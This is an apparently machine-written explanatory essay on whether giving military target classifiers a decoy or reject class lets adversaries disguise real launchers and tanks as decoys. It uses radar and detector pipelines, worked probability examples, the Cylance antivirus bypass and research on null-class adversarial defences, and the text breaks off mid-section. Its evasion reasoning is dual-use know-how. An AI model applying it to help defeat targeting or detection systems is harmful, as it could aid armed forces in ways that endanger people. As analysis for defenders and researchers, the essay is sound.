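# Disguising real military equipment as decoys or clutter to evade target classifiers

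## How a target classifier dismisses objects, and how a real target can be dismissed

A target classifier is a model that labels a detection from a military sensor as a type of military target or as something that is not a target. Suppose an army runs one on its reconnaissance drones, and its enemy owns both real M270 rocket launchers and inflatable decoys built to be mistaken for them. After wasting several missiles on the decoys, the drone operators train the classifier to recognise and dismiss them. The enemy responds by disguising a real launcher as a decoy. Its crew cover the vehicle in glossy fabric with false seams, screen the engine's heat and park where a decoy might stand. The drone's camera detects the launcher, but the classifier labels it a decoy, so the drone flies on.

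The disguised launcher is hypothetical, but inflatable copies of real launchers exist. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes Russian footage of a drone homing in on an inflatable M270, and a blogger cited by Kyiv Post said that Russian forces fired a 3-million-dollar Iskander-M missile at one in August 2024. Soldiers also learn to recognise decoys. Business Insider reported the claim by Ukraine's 116th Mechanized Brigade that it had identified an inflatable Russian T-72 tank as a fake. In missile defence, making a real warhead look like a decoy is called anti-simulation.

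### From detection to action

The steps between a sensor and a decision are clearest in radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical SAR processing chain to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory. A pre-screening stage quickly scans the whole image, discards regions that obviously hold no target and keeps "regions of interest". A discrimination stage examines those regions more closely and removes false alarms caused by clutter, meaning terrain, debris and other background that returns a signal to the sensor. A classifier then names the type of target, and a person or weapon system decides whether to act on that label.

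The early stages are crude by design. As El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues (2018) explain in *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*, the load of data shrinks along the chain while the complexity of the processing grows, so the pre-screener has to be cheap. In its textbook form it compares two likelihoods for a patch of pixels x:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{target})}{p(x \mid \text{background})} > \alpha$$

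If the ratio exceeds the threshold α, the patch goes forward. Many popular versions of this test model only the background and send forward any patch that poorly matches the surrounding ground.

The system can therefore dismiss a launcher at several stages. If the launcher's echo fits the surrounding ground, it never becomes a region of interest. Missile-defence engineers use a related step, called bulk filtering, to discard objects that match the expected target poorly without examining them closely. If the discrimination stage scores the launcher as clutter, the classifier never receives it. If the classifier does receive it, it may still assign a label that nobody acts on.

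Detectors for camera images combine much of this chain in one network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. Military researchers are testing the same detectors that civilians use. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested six versions of YOLO and two of DETR, both families of general-purpose detector, on a new European military dataset with aerial and ground views. The ways civilian detectors miss objects are therefore relevant here, although a trial on a dataset is little evidence of what any army has fielded.

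### How an object gets dismissed

A reject class is any output label that causes an object to be ignored. The plainest kind is an explicit class for decoys or for confusers, which are real objects that are not targets but resemble one to the sensor, as a fuel truck may resemble a launcher. Write T for the set of target labels, R for the set of reject labels, and p_y(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to label y. The classifier dismisses x when

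$$\max_{r \in R} p_r(x) > \max_{t \in T} p_t(x)$$

To exploit this rule, an adversary has to raise the score of some reject label above the score of every target label.

Work with ties to the US Air Force shows how such a class looks in practice. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained radar classifiers on ten "mission targets" and on three vehicles that all carried the label −1, for confuser. They kept further vehicles out of training, to test whether the system would reject confusers it had never met. But their system does not simply output −1 as the likeliest label. It measures the length of the vector of features just before the network's last layer, averages that length over an ensemble of networks to get a number F(x), and applies

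$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } F(x) < \delta \\ \arg\max_c z_c(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where z_c(x) is the combined score for target c. Training pushes F towards zero for confusers and penalises any mission target whose F falls below 50. This makes the design a hybrid. Examples of confusers shape the features, but a threshold does the rejecting, and a real target that produces weak features for whatever reason gets the label −1 without resembling any particular confuser.

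The choice of δ matters too. Flynn and colleagues pick the value that maximises the share of confusers flagged minus the share of real targets flagged, so flagging one more percentage point of real targets counts as much as missing one more percentage point of confusers. That is reasonable for comparing networks in a laboratory, but a commander might weigh a missed launcher against a wasted missile differently.

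Flynn and colleagues built their dataset partly from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of vehicles from the late 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes earlier work by Schumacher and Rosenbach and by Schumacher and Schiller, who found that several methods score highly on MSTAR by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating such scores to real conditions. If a classifier relies on the ground around a vehicle, disguising only the vehicle might have less effect than expected, while an accidental change of scene might have more.

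A classifier can have a reject class even if nobody set out to build one. Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, gave a widely used detector K object classes plus a catch-all "background" class, numbered 0. For each region of the image the network outputs probabilities p_0, p_1, …, p_K that add up to one, so

$$\max_{k \geq 1} p_k(x) \leq 1 - p_0(x)$$

If the background probability is 0.9, no target label can score above 0.1, and the detector discards the region at any ordinary confidence threshold. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), assigns an equivalent "no object" class to every prediction that matches no labelled object. Such a class covers far more than empty ground, because training teaches a detector to find the labelled objects and ignore everything else in the picture. If the training images contain inflatable tanks that nobody labelled, the detector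 may learn to recognise decoys and class them as background.

Background can also displace an object that the detector has already found. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to objects from unfamiliar classes in a detector that keeps only a limited number of its highest-scoring predictions per image. The detector located 61% of these objects and correctly labelled them as unknown, but then dropped them in the final selection because patches of background scored higher. The study used everyday photographs and objects that were new to the detector, whereas a disguised launcher belongs to a class the detector knows.

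Some classifiers have no reject label at all and dismiss objects by score. A rejection threshold is a confidence level below which the classifier declines to name a target. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, write it in general form: output the predicted class if a certainty measure M(x) is at least t, and "don't know" otherwise. The usual M(x) is the highest class probability. Where to put t depends on what a rejection costs. Under Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates, a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the best policy is to reject when

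$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \leq 1 - c$$

If the penalty c for rejecting an object is 0.3, the classifier identifies a target only when its top probability exceeds 0.7. Lowering c to 0.1 raises that threshold to 0.9, so the classifier rejects more objects. A low penalty is justified only if ignoring a real launcher would do little harm.

Low confidence covers two situations that Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. An object may be ambiguous, falling where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, or it may be novel, too unlike anything in the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims at novelty, by scoring how unlike the training data an input is. A common choice is the energy score, which Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, define from the network's raw class scores f_1(x), …, f_C(x):

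$$S(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}, \qquad \text{reject if } S(x) < \lambda$$

By convention, researchers set λ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which means the filter rejects one in twenty even with no adversary present. It also accepts some unfamiliar inputs. For one standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the plain energy score at this setting let through 57% of unfamiliar images on average. The best variant that Hassan and colleagues tried on that network reduced this to 17%.

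In most of this literature, a rejected input goes to a human. Hendrickx and colleagues describe deferring to an expert, and Hassan and colleagues want unfamiliar inputs flagged for review. A target classifier may use the same formulas without sending rejected objects to anyone. Whether a low score protects a disguised launcher therefore depends heavily on who, if anyone, reviews the rejected objects.

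### Two ways to be wrong

An object is either a real target or not, and the system either engages it or ignores it. An object counts as "engaged" if the system treats it as a real target, even if a person must still approve the shot.

| | Engaged | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **Real target** | Correct engagement | False dismissal: a working launcher stays in the field |
| **Decoy or other non-target** | False engagement: a weapon goes to waste, or hits something harmless | Correct dismissal |

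Strikes on false targets tend to be discovered. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers writing for the Modern War Institute, sketch a scenario in which Russia strikes what looks like the radar of a Patriot air defence battery. State media post the video, and bloggers then spot the mistake because the footage shows a nonstandard generator, interceptors that seem to be made of wood, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck.

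A false dismissal produces no strike and no footage. If there is a log, the entry for a real launcher labelled "decoy" looks the same as those for rubber decoys. If the launcher fires the next day, the enemy will learn that a launcher is nearby, but not that its own drone flew over it and dismissed it. To find that out, someone would have to review the dismissed detections, which is the work the reject class was meant to avoid.

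*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in the standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects in images. Detectors discard every prediction below a confidence threshold, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score applies only to the predictions that remain. In one part of the benchmark, up to 59% of the images had no remaining predictions. Because the usual metrics cover only the predictions that exist, a detector could miss most of the unfamiliar objects and still score well.

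### Hiding, looking strange and looking harmless

Disguises differ in which step of the chain they disrupt. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020), a paper on animal camouflage, distinguishes crypsis, in which an animal avoids detection, from masquerade, in which a predator detects the animal but mistakes it for something unimportant, such as a twig.

Ordinary military camouflage is crypsis, or blending into the background. A net that matches the forest floor is meant to keep the pre-screener from detecting the launcher beneath it, and this requires no reject class other than the background.

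A disguise can also leave the object in plain view but make it look unfamiliar, so that the classifier has no confident label for it. The same net may have either effect, depending on distance. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used photographs of armoured vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, mostly taken close up and at ground level. The vehicles remained clearly visible, but their types were hard to tell apart. Looking unfamiliar helps the adversary only if the system ignores objects it cannot identify. A classifier that must always pick some target label will give one to the unfamiliar object too, and a system that sends such objects to an analyst may draw extra attention to it.

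The main subject here is masquerade, in which real equipment resembles something the classifier recognizes and ignores. This disguise depends on what the observer has learned. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes an experiment in which domestic chicks met twig-like caterpillars on a blank background, where the caterpillars could not blend in. Chicks that had experience of twigs approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that had none. The same logic applies to a target classifier. A launcher gains nothing from looking inflatable if the classifier has not learned to recognize inflatable launchers and labels anything of that shape "M270".

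To pass as a decoy, a real vehicle must reproduce the flaws that distinguish the decoy from the real thing, and a better decoy has fewer of them. For an inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank, the maker Inflatech told Janes (2023) that the "granularity" is 0.2 metres in visible light, 0.6 metres in heat and 4 metres electronically, presumably the size of the smallest detail that the decoy reproduces. A real tank would have to hide its finer detail from several kinds of sensor at once. Because the decoy weighs only 44 kilograms, the tank should preferably also leave no tracks in soft ground.

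### The question in dispute

Without a reject class for decoys, a targeting system may fire a missile at every convincing inflatable. Adding the class saves some of those missiles, but it also gives real launchers a way to escape by looking fake. Whether the class helps the adversary overall depends on which effect is larger.

An adversary who wants to imitate a decoy class has to know or guess that the class exists and which features trigger it. This is a targeted attack, a change to an input meant to produce one chosen wrong label, and it may be harder than causing just any error. The difficulty depends on which kind of rejection the designer has used, because "background" and "low confidence" are much broader categories than "inflatable M270" and so easier to trigger. The disguise also has to leave a launcher able to drive, communicate and fire.

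The remaining disagreements are about how the other side responds. An army that expects real launchers to pose as fakes can re-examine or shoot at some of the objects it dismisses, but either policy uses resources. Little is public about the labels that fielded systems use or what happens to the objects they reject. Any estimate of the balance therefore depends on how well evidence from neighbouring fields transfers.

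## The case that a decoy class gives the adversary something to imitate

In *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), eleven physicists and engineers assessed a planned US missile defence that would fire interceptors at nuclear warheads as they coasted through space. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, organised the study with a security programme at MIT. The report recommended shelving the plan. As part of its case, it pointed out that an attacker could exploit the defence's method of discarding decoys.

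The defence needed such a method because interceptors were scarce. One missile can carry many balloons, and in space no air slows light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Sessler and colleagues consider an attack with two warheads and 500 decoys against a defence with 250 interceptors. If the defence cannot tell the objects apart, it has less than a 50% chance of intercepting each warhead, even if it fires all its interceptors.

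Bulk filtering, which quickly discards poor matches, is meant to prevent this. But if the attacker disguises the warhead, the defence may discard it too. Sessler and colleagues add that the attacker could release at least one decoy that looks like a bare warhead, to give the defence something to shoot at.

Most of what the group wrote about anti-simulation concerns a more modest aim. If a warhead sits inside one of many identical balloons, the defence has to shoot at all of them or guess, and it may guess right. The attacker does better if a filter discards the warhead, because then nobody shoots at it, but this can happen only if the defence has a rule for ignoring objects. Sessler and colleagues discuss this possibility in a single paragraph and report no test of it.

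### From bulk filtering to a decoy class

A bulk filter discards anything that doesn't look like a warhead, so an attacker has many disguises to choose from. A decoy class is narrower because it discards only what looks like a known decoy. The argument that a decoy class still helps an adversary starts from what counts as a successful disguise.

A tank escapes only if the classifier gives it a reject label, because a tank mistaken for another tank is still a target. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained radar classifiers on simulated images and found that they mistook the Soviet T-72 tank for its predecessor, the T-62, in 20.4% of T-72 images. Overall accuracy was 87.9%, but it rose to 92.1% when either answer counted as "main battle tank", so about a third of the errors would not have mattered to a commander who wanted to hit tanks. Camouflage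 can cause the same kind of error, as with the vehicles in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, where six of the seven camouflaged types had a barrel, turret, hull and tracks.

The one exception is a classifier that applies its threshold to each target class separately. Suppose it gives a vehicle a 45% chance of being a T-72, a 45% chance of being a T-62 and a 10% chance of being background. If the threshold is 70%, it will dismiss the vehicle despite calculating a 90% chance that it is a tank. A designer can avoid this by adding up the target probabilities before applying the threshold.

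Most classifiers can already dismiss an object as background, but a tank would have to look like a field or a forest to pass for background. A decoy class is much easier to imitate, because people build decoys to resemble real equipment, sometimes very closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019) describes two trials in 1997 and 1998 in which an American interceptor's sensor flew past a mock warhead and a set of other objects, and could not distinguish some of them from the warhead. Later intercept tests used decoys that looked clearly different from the warhead. A designer who trains a classifier to dismiss convincing decoys is training it to ignore objects that look almost like targets.

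The adversary also knows what the decoys look like because it makes them. It can park a real launcher beside an inflatable one and compare the two through its own cameras and radars. The defender has to work from the decoys it has found and identified. Flynn and colleagues call the confusers used in training "in-library", and the adversary decides which decoys are available to include.

An adversary may be able to tell when the enemy has learned to recognise its decoys. Édouard Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, expects a system trained on confirmed examples to label a known fake signature. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) includes this prediction in a discussion of how decoys lose their value after first exposure, and describes the effect of deception on automated classifiers as proposed, not observed.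 If he is right, decoys that stop drawing fire are a hint that the enemy now ignores their signature. A patient adversary could also teach the enemy a signature of its choosing, though this is speculation. It would give its cheap decoys a conspicuous flaw, wait until the enemy ignored anything with that flaw, and then add the flaw to real launchers.

Sessler and colleagues also argue that the defence has to choose and build its hardware first, so the attacker can wait, study it and tailor the disguise. Gronlund (2000), a member of the same study group, adds in *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* that years of public testing would reveal the American sensors, while the United States would learn little about the attacker's countermeasures. Gronlund reports that some critics said a small state could not test its countermeasures well enough to rely on them, and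 others said the United States would upgrade the system in response. Gronlund answered that the attacker could test on the ground or from aircraft, and that new defensive hardware would take years to field.

The answer about upgrades is weaker for a target classifier because retraining a network can be much faster than building a radar. An adversary who moves last may soon face a retrained classifier. But the defender has to notice false dismissals before it can retrain, and they are hard to notice.

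One disguise may work for several kinds of equipment, because designers can put different things under one reject label, as Flynn and colleagues did with their confusers. Suppose inflatable tanks, launchers and radars all have shiny fabric, visible seams and no engine heat. If a classifier learns these as the marks of decoys, it might dismiss a real tank, launcher or radar that has the same fabric and heat screening. The training data and the way the designer divides up the labels determine whether the classifier learns such general marks or the look of a specific decoy, such as an inflatable T-72.

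### A worked example

The effect of a nearby reject class is easiest to see with invented numbers. A classifier gives each label y a raw score z_y, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a real tank scores 4.0 for "tank" and 1.0 for "background". The designer then adds a "decoy" label, and the tank scores 2.5 for it because it looks a lot like an inflatable tank.

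| | Background only | Decoy class added |
|---|---|---|
| Tank score | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Decoy score | none | 2.5 |
| Background score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "tank" | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gap to dismissal | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Adding the decoy class halves the gap to dismissal, which is the tank score minus the highest reject score. If the crew then applies a disguise that lowers the tank score by 0.8 and raises the decoy score by 0.8, the decoy score exceeds the tank score, 3.3 to 3.2, and the classifier dismisses the tank. With the original classifier, "tank" would still have had a probability of 0.90 under the same disguise, assuming the background score didn't change.

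A rejection threshold can make the problem worse. If the system acts only on probabilities of at least 0.8, it engages the undisguised tank when using the original classifier but not when using the new one.

If the other scores stay fixed, adding a reject class cannot widen the gap, because the gap depends on the highest reject score and another class cannot lower that maximum. In practice, the designer has to retrain the network, which changes the other scores. To separate tanks from decoys, the network may learn to rely on features that decoys lack, such as a hot engine, and a real tank may then score higher than before. If retraining produced scores of 5.5 for tank, 2.0 for decoy and 1.0 for background, the gap would be 3.5, wider than it was originally.

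The gap is also a poor measure of effort. Doubling every score would double the gap without changing any decision, and the table doesn't show how much fabric or paint it takes to move a score by 0.8.

A more general version of the argument avoids the problem with retraining. Let x be the sensor's reading of a real tank, and let d be its reading of a decoy that the classifier correctly dismisses. Consider all the readings on the straight line between them:

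$$x_s = (1-s)\,x + s\,d, \qquad 0 \leq s \leq 1$$

At s = 0 the classifier names a target, and at s = 1 it dismisses the object. Since a network's scores change continuously, the decision has to flip at some point s* along the way. The change needed to reach that point has size

$$s^{*}\,\lVert d - x \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert d - x \rVert$$

To be dismissed as a decoy, the tank never has to change by more than the difference between itself and the decoy, and a smaller change may be enough. The better the decoy, the smaller that difference. This holds however retraining has shifted the scores, provided that the classifier still identifies both the tank and the decoy correctly. A classifier that correctly dismisses excellent decoys must therefore dismiss some readings very close to a real tank's.

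That result is fairly strong, but it concerns sensor readings, and a crew may not be able to produce a vehicle that gives a reading halfway between a tank's and a balloon's. The result also does not rule out that the boundary with "background" was already just as close, in which case adding the decoy class did not make evasion easier.

### The Cylance bypass

The closest case from deployed software is the antivirus product CylancePROTECT. It used a neural network to classify files as malicious or benign, then blocked the malicious ones and allowed the benign ones to run, so "benign" served as a reject class. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that it could make malicious files pass as benign.

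Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that Cylance's antivirus measured about 7,000 features of a file and turned them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). A second mechanism then compared the file with a few dozen families of programs that the company had singled out, and could overrule the score. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company had listed known harmless programs there to avoid false alarms. A decoy class has much the same purpose, since it is meant to avoid wasting missiles on decoys.

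The researchers first considered making malware resemble a program on this list of exceptions, but decided this was unlikely to work because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. They reasoned, however, that if the company had also trained the main network to pass these programs, the network might give too much weight to their contents. They copied harmless text from one of the exceptions, a popular online game, into malicious files without changing the malicious code. The scores jumped, and one well-known hacking tool went from −852 to 999.

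Skylight Cyber reported that all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 got past the product. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, about 84% passed, according to Vice, and Skylight Cyber raised the share to 88.5% by adding more of the same material. The product also failed to stop altered files that the researchers ran on machines it protected.

The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), said that the bypass was not universal and that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the company's own tests found a success rate of 50%. Even this lower rate is bad for a security product, and according to the notice, an attacker would need little effort either way.

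Cylance responded by adding checks for tampering, training the network to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published version of the trick, but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features to find another. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, told Vice that the bias towards games was there for a reason and would be hard to remove without bringing back false alarms. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, expected a quicker fix but conceded that, when the network was learning what good files look like, it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

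The product's list of exceptions is the nearest equivalent to a narrow decoy class, but the researchers gave up on imitating anything on it. Instead, they fooled the main network, where a few features of harmless programs could outweigh everything else in the file. They also only inferred that the exceptions and the network's bias had a common origin. The case is therefore good evidence that a classifier can learn to give harmless-looking features too much weight, and that one trick can then work for hundreds of different threats. It is weaker evidence that an adversary can copy a narrowly defined class of harmless objects.

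According to the CERT Coordination Center's notice, the company learned of the flaw on 18 July and patched it on 21 July, although Skylight Cyber reported in September that the home edition was still vulnerable. Three days is much shorter than the years that Gronlund expected for missile-defence hardware. But the company knew about the flaw only because the researchers had published it, whereas an army that found a way past its enemy's drones would keep it secret.

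### Where tanks differ from files

The researchers only had to add material to a file, and the malicious code ran exactly as before. A tank crew can also add things, such as fabric, false seams and paint. Russian forces have tried striped camouflage to confuse Ukrainian drones, as Amos Chapple describes in *Камуфляж «зебри»* ("Zebra camouflage"), though the aim seems to be to look unfamiliar rather than like a decoy. Taking things away is much harder, because a tank that is ready to fight still has its weight, its metal hull and an engine that gets hot.

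Much therefore depends on how the classifier combines evidence. In Cylance's product, harmless text could cancel out signs of malice, so adding such text was enough to evade detection. If a target classifier likewise lets shiny fabric cancel out a warm engine, adding the fabric may be enough to make a tank pass as a decoy. But if engine heat rules out the decoy label regardless of what else the sensor detects, the fabric won't work unless the crew also hides the heat.

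The researchers also had their own copy of the product and could read the score after every attempt. An army might capture an enemy drone and study its classifier, but otherwise it sees only whether the enemy attacks its vehicles, and a tank can survive a drone's pass for many reasons unrelated to its disguise. Unlike a file's contents, a tank's appearance also changes with angle, distance and time of day, so a disguise that works on one pass may fail on the next.

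Missile warheads are easier to disguise than tanks. Sessler and colleagues estimate that changing a warhead's shape can alter its radar reflection by several orders of magnitude, and that a different coating can change its infrared signature more than tenfold. A warhead coasting through space carries no crew and does not have to drive or shoot, so it can stay inside a balloon the whole time. A rocket launcher under a false skin has to come out from under it or fire through it to be useful.

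## The case that a decoy class still leaves the adversary worse off

A false skin that delays a launcher's first shot already helps the side hunting it, and the disguise burdens the crew in other ways. The crew has to keep the engine cold or screened, so the launcher is slow to leave when it comes under artillery fire. Soldiers also have to fit the skin, repair it and refit it after every move. A launcher that can't fire for half the day may do only half the damage, even if it survives. It is unclear how large these burdens are for real vehicles, and ordinary netting imposes some of them too.

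To pass off a real launcher as a decoy, the adversary also has to give up hiding it. Armies place fake launchers where the enemy will see them, so a real one that imitates them has to stand in similar places. A drone crew that cannot tell decoys from real launchers may attack it, and a crew that takes it for a decoy may still fire because it has munitions to spare or doubts its own judgement. If crews do ignore decoys, as the disguise requires, the adversary's decoys no longer draw missiles. The case for a decoy class rests on the adversary losing the protection that decoys gave all its launchers in exchange for disguising some of them.

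### What the class saves

A launcher can escape even if the classifier has no decoy class, since detectors like Girshick's can already classify it as background. An army that keeps hitting inflatables will also look for ways to save missiles. It can require more confidence before firing, which spares faint or half-hidden launchers along with the poor fakes. Or it can fire at only some of the objects that look like launchers, and a real one may then survive just because there are so many fakes around it.

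A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose drones find L real launchers and D decoys that look the same to them, and the army has M missiles, fewer than the number of objects. Each missile destroys the object it is fired at. With no way to tell the objects apart, the army picks at random, and the expected number of launchers destroyed is

$$H_0 = M \cdot \frac{L}{L + D}$$

Now add a decoy class that correctly dismisses a share q_D of the decoys and wrongly dismisses a share q_L of the real launchers. If the remaining objects still outnumber the missiles, the army destroys

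$$H_1 = M \cdot \frac{L(1-q_L)}{L(1-q_L) + D(1-q_D)}$$

H₁ is larger than H₀ exactly when q_L is smaller than q_D, so when missiles are scarce, the class helps as long as it dismisses a smaller share of launchers than of decoys.

With 10 launchers, 90 decoys, 20 missiles and a class that catches 80% of the decoys, the results are as follows.

| Share of real launchers dismissed | Launchers left | Objects left | Launchers destroyed |
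|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy class | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 19 | 1.0 |

Even if half the launchers pass as decoys, the army destroys more than twice as many as it would without the decoy class. The adversary has to pass off 80% of its launchers as decoys to reduce its losses to what they would be without the class.

Better recognition of decoys would not raise that 80%. Firing 20 missiles at random among 100 objects already destroys a fifth of the launchers, so an army that dismisses more than four fifths of them as decoys must do worse. The limit falls as the army gets more missiles. With 100 missiles, it could hit every object and destroy all ten launchers, so a decoy class could only save missiles. If using the class led the army to dismiss half the launchers, it would save 77 missiles but leave five launchers intact,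 or about 15 missiles saved per surviving launcher. An army that fires cheap drones might not find that worthwhile, while one that fires ballistic missiles might accept it.

The saving also depends on fakes being common. If 90 of the 100 objects were real, random shooting with 20 missiles would destroy 18 launchers, and the decoy class could add at most two. The calculation also treats q_L and q_D as independent, although good decoys bring the two values closer together. If a decoy were a perfect copy, the classifier would have to dismiss the same share of launchers and decoys, and the decoy class would make no difference. Finally, the calculation assumes that neither army changes its behaviour, though each would adapt once it understood what the other was doing.

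### Filling the space between classes

A separate argument for an extra class comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. An ordinary classifier assigns every possible input to one of its classes, even in the vast regions where it had no training examples. A classifier trained only on types of tank will label a haystack as some type of tank. If an extra class takes over those empty regions, an attacker has less room to find a wrong label, and the classifier is less likely to label an odd-looking fake as a target.

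Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why the empty regions are a problem for a common kind of network, built from "ReLU" units. Far enough from the training data in any direction, each class score f_k becomes a straight line. The class whose line rises fastest, call it k*, then pulls away from the others, and its probability approaches certainty:

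$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_{k^*}(\alpha x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here α measures how far the input has moved in the direction x. As α grows and the input becomes more outlandish, the network becomes more confident. An explicit reject class can fix this if its score rises fastest in every direction.

Vernekar and colleagues tested the idea on two clusters of points on a plane. They gave the reject class examples from a thin zone around each cluster, and the network then also rejected points far outside that zone. A network trained instead to be unsure about the same examples was still highly confident about many distant points. When the training examples came from the whole plane around the clusters, both methods worked. They found no guarantee that the network would always assign the outer regions to the reject class, and their automatic method of generating examples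 covered only part of the boundary. Surrounding a class with examples is much harder for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Null labels and dustbins

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained an extra class called NULL on adversarial examples. They first trained a classifier in the usual way, then attacked it and recorded how much of each image they had to change before it gave a wrong label. If changing up to 5% of the pixels fooled it on half the images, an image with 5% of its pixels changed would get a NULL probability of 0.5. Finally, they trained the network on a mixture of clean and altered images with these graded labels.

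In the handwritten digit example, the network learned to assign "3" a probability of 0.9 when shown a clean image of a 3. For an altered 3 with a NULL probability of 0.5, the training label was 0.45 for "3", 0.5 for NULL and 0.05 shared among the other nine digits. Grading the labels matters because ordinary images also differ slightly from the training data, so a network that rejected every small deviation would reject many ordinary images.

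Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on digits and on German traffic signs. Their attacker could not see inside the network, so it built a substitute, made images that fooled the substitute, and tried them on the original. Against an ordinary network, this produced the attacker's chosen digit 66% of the time at one attack strength and 78% at twice that strength. Against the NULL network, no attack on the digits succeeded. On traffic signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, rising from 99.35% to 99.46% for digits and falling from 97.77% to 97.37% for signs.

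In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) called their extra class a "dustbin" and got good results without training it on attacks. They filled it with unrelated images and with blends, each the average of two images from different classes. A blend of a cat and a dog lies between the two classes, which is where many adversarial examples end up. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships, they used 15,000 unrelated photographs and 15,000 blends.

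How well the dustbin class works depends on what it is trained on. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it only on the output of one type of attack, it caught every altered image from that attack and its close relatives, but only 1.5% of those from a very different attack and fewer than 1% of unrelated photographs. The mixture of photographs and blends generalised better. On CIFAR-10, it caught 85% to 92% of images from three collections not used in training. In a harder task with 100 classes, however, it caught only 16% of one unfamiliar collection. An army that trains a decoy class on last year's inflatables might similarly miss decoys of a new design.

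Students at the US Naval Postgraduate School also tested the idea in their theses. In *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup*, Andrianopoulos (2023), a Greek army captain, added a "none of the above" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 91% to 95%, and it became immune to some popular attacks. In *Reducing Adversarial Failures in Neural Networks Using "None of the Above" Class Priors*, Mendolia (2023) acknowledged that earlier versions had done less well against more complex attacks. Mendolia biased the network towards answering "none of the above", which reduced the success of some of those attacks.

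### What later testing found

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because many of the attacks were poorly suited to the defence. A standard attack pushes an image away from its correct label and stops at the first wrong label it reaches. If an extra class surrounds the correct one, the image often ends up in the extra class and the attack appears to fail. An attacker who knows about the extra class can design the attack to avoid it.

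Researchers in the wider field had already learned to distrust early results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences by tailoring an attack to each, even though the original papers had included tailored attacks. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) pointed out that methods for recognising unfamiliar objects, including those that add a class for them, fail when an attacker alters the images.

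In the most direct test, *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) studied how seven attacks on image classifiers and one on a language classifier failed against a "none of the above" class, and then adapted the attacks. They concluded that adding such a class alone does not solve the problem of evasion. This undercuts the claim that an extra class makes a classifier secure, but it does not affect the calculation about missiles, which assumes only that the class dismisses decoys more often than launchers.

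### When a rejection counts as a success

The more serious objection concerns how these experiments keep score. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, state the usual rule openly. Let y be the correct label and O(x′) the label that the defended classifier gives to an altered input x′. An attack that seeks any wrong label succeeds only if

$$O(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad O(x') \neq \text{null}$$

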